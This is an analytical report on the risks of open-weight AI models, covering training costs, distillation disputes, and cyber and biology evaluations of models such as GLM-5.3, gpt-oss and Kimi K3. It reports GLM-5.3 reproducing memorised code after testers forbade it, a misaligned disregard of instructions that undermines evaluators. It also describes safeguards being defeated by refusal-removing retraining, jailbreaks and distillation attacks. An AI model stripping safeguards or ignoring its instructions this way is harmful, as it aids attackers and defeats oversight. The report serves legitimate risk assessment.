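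The rate of algorithmic progress is less certain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That equals an efficiency gain of 2.8× a year (1.8× to 5.3×). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tested many of the individual improvements and found that much of the gain appears only in large training runs, so small developers have benefited less than the average suggests.

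Both papers measure how well models predict text, which leaves out most of the gains from post-training. Estimates based on what models can do tend to be higher, and the 6× row allows for that. Pilz and colleagues cite two older cases that suggest slower rates. The cost of training an image classifier to a set accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or about 3.8× a year including hardware improvements. In 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of its 2020 price, a fall of about 3.2× a year. At that rate, the cost would take four years to fall from $100 million to $1 million.

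A range of two to five years is about as precise as the evidence allows. This estimate covers only the chips for the final training run, not salaries, data or failed attempts.

### Training spread over many small sites

A developer without a large data centre could try to combine many small ones. This used to be impractical because chips in a training run exchange results after every step, and the internet is too slow for that. *DiLoCo* (Douillard and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, describes a way to exchange results less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps, then the sites combine their changes and continue from the result. In tests on small models, eight groups of chips matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

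The company Prime Intellect used this approach in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1 on machines spread over three continents. The model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, which comes to 6 × 10²² FLOP. Covenant-72B, one of the largest such models published by early 2026, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Its developers reported results similar to those of Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023. A single cluster at the limit in the November 2026 chip rule could do the same amount of training in under three weeks.

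In *How Far Can Decentralized Training over the Internet Scale?* (2025), the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized training runs used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier runs. The compute used in decentralized runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, the gap would close in about five years, but the decentralized projects started out tiny and can't keep growing that fast without recruiting far more chips. For now, the method is more useful to hobbyists and small companies than to anyone trying to build a frontier model in secret.

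### Further training of a published model

The estimates so far assume that people can use only models they have trained themselves. With an open-weight model, they can start from the model its developer has already trained.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, about two months after GLM-5.2. The company said it had kept the same base model and that every gain came from post-training. According to the business news site KrASIA, the model's score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws into working attacks on V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. *GLM-5.3* (2026), by the IT company noze, reports that on ExploitGym, a larger set of similar tasks, the number solved within two hours rose from 29 to 105 out of 869. Gains were smaller elsewhere, such as on Agents' Last Exam, where the score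 rose from 23.8 to 28.5.

These are Z.ai's own figures, and the company sells access to the model. ExploitBench is also an imperfect measure, since models sometimes earn credit by exploiting a flaw other than the one being tested, though an attacker could use either. But outside evidence also indicates that GLM-5.3 is more capable than GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 ranks second and GLM-5.2 fifth on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects, and Anthropic, a competitor, found that GLM-5.3 completed some attack tasks on which GLM-5.2 had always failed, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026).

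GLM-5.2's weights were already public under a licence that allows modification, so others could start from the same model as Z.ai, though without the same means of improving it. Z.ai attributes its improvements to more compute and a larger, more varied set of training environments. These are simulated workplaces where a model attempts a task, software checks the result, and training reinforces what worked. Some of the tasks resemble several days of work by a senior engineer.

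Nathan Lambert, writing in his newsletter Interconnects (*GLM-5.3*), attributes the result mainly to Z.ai's skill and to its habit of releasing models within days of finishing them. He also cites reports that American data companies sell training environments to Chinese developers, though he is unsure how large this trade is. If such environments are for sale, a well-funded start-up could buy part of what Z.ai has. Neither Lambert nor KrASIA gives a figure for the compute involved, so it is hard to say how small a team could repeat the work.

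Z.ai also says it did not train GLM-5.3 specifically for cybersecurity, and that its skill at it came from general software engineering practice. A developer with no interest in cyberattacks could therefore produce a model that is good at them.

### Distillation and the dispute over it

The most useful outputs for distillation include the reasoning that the stronger model writes out before its conclusion. In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek describes fine-tuning an open-weight Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1. The resulting model solved 72.6% of the problems on a mathematics test. When DeepSeek trained the same base model by trial and error, without R1's answers, it solved 47%. R1 itself solved 79.8%, so the copy came close to the original with a small part of the effort.

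DeepSeek owned the model it distilled in that experiment, and developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's closed model against its terms of use. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gave much larger numbers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July, and 3.4 million to Z.ai in June and July.

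American security agencies made similar accusations on 8 September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

The best-supported claim is that someone collected Claude's outputs on a very large scale, because Anthropic can see the traffic on its own service. Anthropic says it identified MiniMax from request metadata and infrastructure indicators, and by matching the timing of the activity to the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a model during the campaign it attributes to MiniMax, the operators redirected nearly half their traffic to the new model within 24 hours. But outsiders can't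 inspect the logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

There is less public evidence of what the companies did with the data. The agencies' advisory has errors or gaps that make its details hard to rely on. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, yet OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have had later versions of V3 in mind. They also list gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone may download, among the models Moonshot distilled. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data, but DeepSeek never presented that figure as a full cost. Its V3 report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

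The dispute is least settled on how much distillation contributed to the strength of Chinese models. Lambert does not consider it the major factor in GLM-5.3, because copying answers doesn't provide training environments or the skill to use them. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, Anthropic maintains that Z.ai distilled cyber capabilities from American models while developing GLM-5.3. Both may be right. Z.ai says all the gains came from post-training, but that does not rule out distillation, because distilled answers can be used as post-training data.

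The accused companies have said little. *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports that none of the six responded to Bloomberg's request for comment on the advisory, and Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* notes that Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters in October. In 2025, DeepSeek answered an earlier version of the charge by telling the reviewers of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though it accepted that its web data would contain some AI-written text.

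China's Ministry of Commerce gave a fuller answer after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling US models to build Kimi K3. In a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, it said that the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and that American companies distil Chinese models too. It also pointed to how soon Chinese models follow American ones, apparently to suggest that there is no time to copy them. That timing is weak evidence, because fine-tuning on distilled answers takes far less time than pre-training. The ministry's charge of a double standard is stronger. Moon (2026) reports in *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* that Elon Musk has admitted that his company xAI used OpenAI's outputs in training.

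Developers of closed models can make distillation harder. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that the company's new defences reduced the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Anthropic expects distillers to adapt and, according to CNN Chile, has not yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get past these defences.

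Even a 99% cut to the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba would leave about 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic measured the fall in data, not in exchanges, and answers without the reasoning are less useful. Still, the new defences probably hinder a company trying to match Claude at everything more than a small team that wants one skill. The small team can also distil an open-weight model, and no one can ban it from doing so.

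### What different actors could do

Running a published model costs much less than training one, but the largest models need more memory than an ordinary computer has. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, so its weights take up about 753 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a user needs at least ten chips, or in practice two standard eight-chip servers. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter lets them fit on one server, usually with some loss of quality. Lambert puts Kimi K3 at about three times the size of GLM-5.2, so it needs roughly two servers when compressed and four at one byte per parameter.

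Renting two servers costs about $770 a day at $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed in its V3 report. A very cheap but slow option is to use software, described by noze, that runs GLM-5.2 on a machine with about 25 gigabytes of memory by reading parts of the model from disk as needed.

For individuals and criminal groups, the ability to run a model may matter more than the ability to train one. Anthropic reports that several profit-seeking criminals, and a lone activist with stolen access keys, used Claude to sustain attacks on many victims. The company believes such campaigns would have required many skilled people a year earlier. A group with a capable open-weight model could attempt similar attacks without a developer monitoring its use.

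The table shows estimates of what each kind of actor could do with an illustrative budget. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, a dollar buys about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Besides money, training a large model takes experienced engineers and hardware, and a state under a chip embargo may have the budget but not the hardware.

| Actor and assumed budget | Train from nothing | Adapt | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
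| Individual, $10,000 | 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, enough for a model of about 1 billion parameters | Fine-tune small and medium open-weight models | Small models at home; GLM-5.2 at home, very slowly; compressed Kimi K3 on rented servers for about two weeks |
| Criminal group, $1 million | 7 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than Covenant-72B | Fine-tune the largest open-weight models, if it can find the skill | Compressed Kimi K3 on rented servers for more than three years |
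| Start-up, $50 million | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to Llama 3.1 405B | Extended post-training and distillation, perhaps on the scale of GLM-5.3 | Any open-weight model, for many customers |
| Large firm, $1 billion | 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, above every legal threshold | The same, on several models at once | Any open-weight model, for millions of users |
| State, several billion dollars | As much as a large firm or more, if it can obtain the chips | Any open-weight model, with secret data if it wishes | Any open-weight model, on isolated military or intelligence networks |

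## Testing what a released model could do in the wrong hands

Budgets show who could retrain a published model, but not how dangerous the result would be. A developer can find that out through worst-case testing, in which it privately builds the dangerous version itself before publishing the weights.

### The steps of a worst-case test

1. Choose the harms. OpenAI, for example, tracks biology, cybersecurity and the ability of models to improve themselves.
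2. Assume the safeguards are gone, so that refusals can't hide what the model is able to do.
3. Give the model the tools, the extra training and the number of attempts that a plausible attacker could afford.
4. Compare the result with human experts, to see how serious the ability is, and with existing models, to see how much of it people already have.
5. Have outsiders repeat the test, because the developer usually wants to publish.

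Developers of open-weight models have often skipped the second and third steps. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of recent models reported how often the published version refuses unsafe requests, although a determined attacker would modify that version first.

A model's refusals can hide much of what it is able to do. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of written questions about creating biological threats because it declined to answer. After OpenAI's researchers retrained it, it scored above 20%, their rough baseline for human experts.

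Further training can also add abilities that the published version lacks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US standards institute NIST, examined GLM-5.2 in July 2026. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, which tests how well models turn known browser flaws into working attacks. Five weeks later, after more post-training of the same base model, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, a result that testing GLM-5.2 as published would not have predicted.

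### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The gpt-oss study is the most detailed public example of a developer carrying out these steps on its own model. OpenAI, which sells access to closed models, published gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers assumed an attacker with skilled engineers, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars to spend on chips, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. That budget equals or somewhat exceeds the criminal group's in the table above, though few criminal groups have such engineers. The researchers also used OpenAI's own best training methods. Their training reduced refusals to nearly zero without hurting the model's general abilities.

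For biology, the researchers gave the model a web browser and trained it on specialist questions and on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. They then ran four tests, made up mostly of harmless questions that stand in for the difficult stages of creating a biological threat. A new test, TroubleshootingBench, was the hardest to pass from memory. Scientists with doctorates wrote down procedures they had carried out themselves that were not available online, introduced an error into each, and asked what would go wrong. Twelve other experts answered the same questions to provide a human baseline.

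The retrained model was good at written questions and at practical knowledge that scientists seldom write down. It was still worse than experts at finding errors in procedures, even though the researchers had trained it to do this.

The researchers compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model whose refusals they had removed. Gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on the test of practical knowledge and lower on the other three. It was generally the strongest open-weight model in the comparison, but it was clearly ahead only on TroubleshootingBench. On most tests, its lead over the best rival was small or within the margin of error. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1.

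The cyber results were weaker. The researchers trained the model on 264 puzzles from public hacking competitions, then tested it on harder puzzles from similar competitions and on five simulated computer networks. Its score on the puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 got through any of the networks without hints. Most failures had little to do with hacking. The model misjudged how long a command would take, or gave up on a promising approach too soon. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional ones. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts when searching a copy of some software at home, but not while trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

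OpenAI classes a model as "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat. It had placed o3 below that level. Since gpt-oss did no better than o3 overall, even after the extra training, the researchers concluded that it was also below the level. They also concluded that publishing it would add little to what other open-weight models already offered. These results contributed to the decision to release it.

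That reasoning depends on OpenAI's own judgment of o3, and on harmless questions being a good substitute for dangerous work. The researchers did not retrain the rival open-weight models they used for comparison, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them, which counts in favour of release. They also say they may have underestimated gpt-oss, because they used small training sets and simple tools and did not try to put back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of its pre-training data.

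The cyber result in particular does not carry over to other models. OpenAI's extra training barely improved gpt-oss at attacking software, whereas Z.ai's general post-training greatly improved GLM. Z.ai may have had better training tasks or a base model with more room to improve. A worst-case test that finds no gain shows only that one team could not improve the model with the data and methods it had.

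### Outside tests of GLM-5.3

At least four outside organisations tested GLM-5.3 within three months of its announcement, and all of them looked at cyberattacks. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, NIST described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity tasks so far, and put it around four months behind the leading American systems.

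Anthropic followed on 29 September with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compares the model with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic announced in April and gave only to selected defenders. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Two equally able models would often differ by that much, one and a half percentage points, through chance. On a second test, which Anthropic built itself, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, which is also too small a gap to be meaningful. It is more informative that Claude Opus 4.6, like GLM-5.2, solved none of those tasks, as Kumari reports.

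Anthropic also had security researchers work alongside the model. In one session, GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in the part of a browser that runs code from web pages and combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, built an attack from two known flaws with 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of computing and $20.40 in fees. The people in the browser session were skilled, so the result is better evidence of how the model could help a skilled attacker than of how it could help a beginner. Anthropic also found that simple techniques overcame GLM-5.3's refusals in 64% to 100% of its simulated tests.

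In October, Irregular, an AI security company whose business includes this kind of testing, reported on tests of longer attacks. Its scenarios draw on real incidents and require a model to choose a route into a simulated network, carry out steps that depend on one another and recover when something fails. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once and refused none. In the successful runs, it moved between machines, wrote its own tools and fixed them when they broke. This was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model.

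### How far open-weight models lag

CAISI's "four months" comes from finding an earlier closed model with about the same score as the open-weight one and counting the months between the two releases. This gap is a rough measure of the adaptation period.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier on cyber tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI used 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, and a smaller set of simulated networks. The main simulation is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

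CAISI's estimates come from a scale that combines many tests. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that solved half the tasks would then solve about 91%. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier on CAISI's scale for all subjects.

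| Open-weight model | Tester and subject | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, all subjects | Not given | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Almost 7 months |
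| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, cyber | Not given | About 4 months |

The lag for one model varies by several months depending on the test, so a lag figure means little unless the test is named. AISI also warned that its estimate was not a prediction of how soon open-weight models would match the unusually large jump that closed models made in April with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Partial evidence came in August, when GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench about four months after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview.

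Another Chinese model, Kimi K3, had not managed this a month earlier. Moonshot released it through its own service on 16 July, and the British and American institutes tested it together before the weights were due to come out. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, above the 24% they measured for GLM-5.2. But it never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On the 32-step network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards for these tests, so the public versions of those models would have helped an attacker less than the scores suggest.

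### Equal scores and unequal ability

Two models can have the same score on a test because the test is too easy to separate them. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview show how much depends on this:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Repairs to public software (SWE-bench Verified) | 75.3% | 89.6% |
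| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Attacks on browser flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 57.2% |

The models look equal if you compare only the first two rows. PortBench is CAISI's own test and is not public, so developers can't train on it. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard programming tests, but on PortBench CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6. Test scores can also hide differences between closed models. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored so close to the maximum on many of the early tests comparing them that the results hid a large difference in their ability to build attacks.

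Parity in one skill is also weak evidence of parity in the next skill an attacker needs. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding and confirming flaws (84.5% to 83.8%) but trailed it at turning flaws into working attacks (54.4% to 78.0%). Mythos 5 is newer than the Mythos Preview that Anthropic used for its comparison, which partly explains why GLM-5.3 looks level with Anthropic's models in one account and well behind in another.

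A real attack takes many steps, so small differences in reliability compound. If each step succeeds with probability p and a single failure ends the attack, an attack of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. With 32 steps, a model that gets 98% of them right completes the attack about 52% of the time, while a model that gets 95% right completes it only 19% of the time. The two models would look almost identical on a test of single steps. Real models can notice a mistake and try another way, so the formula underestimates their chance of success, but short tasks hardly measure this ability to recover.

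Irregular uses scenarios because, as its *CyScenarioBench* argues, isolated tasks miss the uncertainty of real campaigns and the way their steps depend on one another. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found the same pattern in the earlier model, which did best on self-contained technical problems. GLM-5.3 has come close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, yet it completed only 3 of Irregular's 13 scenarios. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, though The Straits Times cautions that the two sets of scenarios were not identical. Astra is also newer and stronger than Mythos Preview, so the gap between the two scenario results reflects both the newer comparison model and the harder kind of test.

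Conversely, Kimi K3 failed to take over the target for any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, but it completed the entire 32-step attack on the simulated company in one of ten attempts. A badly maintained network may have openings that are much easier to exploit than a flaw in a modern browser. So a poor score at building sophisticated attacks is not good evidence that a model is harmless to a small business with old software.

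### Scores that are too high

A model may do well on a test because its training data contained the answers. Irregular's researchers planted flaws in open-source software and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. A review of the transcripts, done partly by AI, found that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that remembers the original software can find the flaw by comparing the original with the altered copy. An attacker looking for an unknown flaw in real software has no clean original to compare, so these successes overstate how much the model could help them.

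Help Net Security explains that in some runs the remembered code gave the model an early clue, while in others it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached. The 80% therefore does not mean that four-fifths of the successes were worthless. In separate tests, Irregular forbade the model to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so. Cutting off internet access doesn't help, because the code is already in the weights. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models.

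ExploitBench has a related weakness. The software flaws it uses and their patches are public, and sometimes analyses and finished attacks are too, so a model may have seen any of these in training. The test also gives the model the patch at the start, so it measures how well the model builds attacks, not how well it finds flaws. This is still useful to know because many organisations are slow to install patches and attackers exploit the delay.

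Laboratory conditions are usually easier for the attacker than real ones. The 32-step network has no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and its designers made sure there is a route through it. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker has to obtain. The target in ExploitBench is one component of the browser running by itself, without the sandbox that normally confines an attack to a small part of the computer.

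The absence of alarms matters most for models that succeed only occasionally. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, which suggests a success rate of about 10%, though a single success is very little evidence. At that rate, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. AISI estimates that a full run on its simulated networks costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. But on a monitored network, the first few failures may alert the defenders. Failures matter less to an attacker who can choose among thousands of poorly monitored networks, because a failure on one does not alert the defenders of the others.

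All these tests also measure a model working alone or with experts. Finding out whether it makes an ordinary person more dangerous requires trials with human participants.

### Scores that are too low

Tests can understate what a model can do, and the fourth of the outside organisations, Japan's AI Safety Institute, nearly published such a result. On 2 October it had concluded from tests of GLM-5.2 that the ability to build advanced attacks had so far spread only to a limited extent among open-weight models. It then ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and got an average of 0.61 points out of 16, well below GLM-5.2's 2.80. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news article, attributes the low score to 32 of the 41 tasks in which GLM-5.3 never submitted its work to the scoring program.

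The institute changed three settings in the software that passes tasks and results to the model, including whether the model could see its own earlier reasoning. GLM-5.3, which had appeared to lag behind, rose to an average of 8.34, the highest of the three models. Claude Opus 4.8 had 5.22, and GLM-5.2 rose only to 3.37. Running all 41 tasks cost an estimated $679. The institute does not know which of the settings raised the scores. It concluded that a model may have an ability that a test fails to show, and that attackers could still bring it out by changing the tools and instructions until something works.

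A tester can guard against this by first checking whether its set-up reproduces known scores. CAISI did so with two of Z.ai's published results for GLM-5.2, one in science and one in mathematics. It also found that leaving out an instruction that Z.ai recommended lowered the mathematics scores by 5 to 10%. Such checks catch many errors, but a mathematics test would probably not have exposed the fault in Japan, which was in how the model used its tools.

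The software around a model can matter as much as the choice of model. In a test by the security company Semgrep, GLM-5.2 scored 39% at detecting one common type of flaw, while two set-ups based on Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37% and 28%. Semgrep's purpose-built system scored between 53% and 61%, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. Semgrep has an interest in that result because it sells tools for finding flaws, but attackers can build specialised systems too.

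Most of the outside tests were not worst-case tests by this standard. AISI did not try to get the most out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed. This probably made little difference for cyberattacks, because the model never refused to build one in CAISI's trials. The omission matters more in biology, where CAISI recorded how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more of these questions than American models did, but this does not show how much the answers would help anyone.

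### Evaluators with a stake

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, and a finding that open-weight models are dangerous supports restrictions that would hurt its competitors more than itself. GLM-5.3 looks closer to the frontier because Anthropic compared it with Mythos Preview instead of Mythos 5. Anthropic also collaborated with the academic researchers who produced ExploitBench and ExploitGym. But it had a commercial reason not to publish a test on which a cheaper rival nearly matches its own model, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can also benefit defenders.

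Sources other than Anthropic support the ExploitBench result. Z.ai reported the equivalent of 8.70 points out of 16, Japan's institute measured 8.34, and CAISI got about 9.8 by counting the best of three attempts at each task. In the Japanese institute's test, GLM-5.3 ran its own code on the target in 7 of 41 tasks, or 17%, with one attempt at each. With so few tasks, chance could explain the difference from Anthropic's 12%. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview reached the top level on 21 of 41 flaws, a higher rate than Anthropic's 56 out of 410 because it counts every flaw on which the model succeeded at least once, while Anthropic counts individual attempts.

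Anthropic's other findings have less support. The 4% on its internal test, the unknown flaws in the browser and the success rates against GLM-5.3's refusals all come from Anthropic alone, although Irregular also met no refusals. Z.ai has mixed incentives, because a high cyber score attracts both customers and regulators. CAISI has no product to sell, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which writes the export rules against Chinese AI companies.

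The best protection against a tester's interests biasing the results is a second test by someone with different interests, early enough to affect the release decision. The British and American institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's own deadline for publishing the weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks to do its own safety testing, but CAISI's assessment appeared about a month after the announcement, when anyone could already have a copy of the weights.

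## Estimating how much harm a release would add

A high score on a dangerous task does not mean that anyone will come to harm. Someone has to want to cause the harm, choose the model as a tool, get past the defences and succeed where they would otherwise have failed. For each kind of attacker, the added harm is roughly:

added harm = attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × harm per success

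"Without it" means that the attacker can still use everything else available, including older models. The formula assumes that a release changes only the success rate. A release may also lead more people to try, or make each success more harmful, and then those terms change too.

Researchers often report uplift as a ratio, which isn't enough to calculate harm. A model that makes success 1.4 times as likely could raise the success rate from 50% to 70%, or from 1% to 1.4%. Over 1,000 attempts, that means 200 more successes in the first case and 4 in the second.

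### The six steps of a marginal-risk assessment

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, divide the estimate into six steps:

1. Threat. Name the harm, the people who would cause it, their resources and how they would use the model.
2. Existing risk. Find out how much of this harm people already cause without open-weight models.
3. Existing defences. List the measures that already limit it, such as spam filters or criminal law.
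4. Evidence of added risk. Show what open-weight models make worse, given the existing risk and defences.
5. Ease of new defences. Estimate how well defenders could respond, including with the same models.
6. Assumptions. State what the conclusion takes for granted and how uncertain it is.

They checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. This does not mean that the dangers were imaginary, only that the studies had not shown an increase in risk. They then worked through two harms themselves, as things stood in early 2024:

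| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images of real people, made without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Attackers, from lone hackers to states, look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target public figures or people they know |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have free automated tools | Photo editors and face-swapping tools; one bot had produced over 100,000 images |
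| Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can take down known images, but little prevents people from making them |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding with open models | Users can fine-tune open models to depict a particular person; several real incidents |
| Ease of new defences | Good, since defenders can use models to search too | Poor, since the models run on a phone or laptop |
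| Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and use them | People will go on misusing the models already published |
| Added risk | Low | Considerable |

Most of the authors worked at universities, but some worked at companies that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

The assessment of software flaws has held up poorly. It assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, but the open-weight GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview within months of Anthropic giving that model to selected defenders. Most organisations were not selected, so they had no head start. GLM-5.3's success in Anthropic's browser tests makes "no known case" much less reassuring than it was in 2024, although it isn't evidence of criminal use.

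The fourth step is easy to skip. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Mindgard, a company that sells AI security services, got an open-weight Kimi model to produce instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. This shows that the safeguards failed, but the instructions add risk only if they are correct and better than what a person could find with a search engine.

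### Who would use the model

Developers often describe the attacker only vaguely, which makes their tests hard to interpret or compare. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) proposes that developers specify six attributes of the attacker before testing: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. Assessors have to add intent, which is not among the six, because it determines what an attacker will attempt. An extortion gang, for example, has no reason to start a pandemic, even if a model might help it do so.

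The table applies these attributes, with an aim added, to three illustrative attackers.

| Attribute | Novice working alone | Criminal group | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill and subject knowledge | Little of either | Good at computing, little biology | Experts in both |
| Organisation and infrastructure | None | Small team, rented or stolen computing | Laboratories and private networks |
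| Money and time | Thousands of dollars, weeks or months | Up to millions, but needs a quick return | Billions, over many years |
| Aim | Varies; very few want mass harm | Money | Espionage, sabotage or weapons |
| What a capable open-weight model adds | Explanations, if the novice can tell good advice from bad | Skilled labour for many attacks at once, with no account to lose | Speed, and privacy from foreign companies |

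A release could add a lot of harm through one kind of attacker and almost none through another, so a test with novices can't show how much a model would help a state. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

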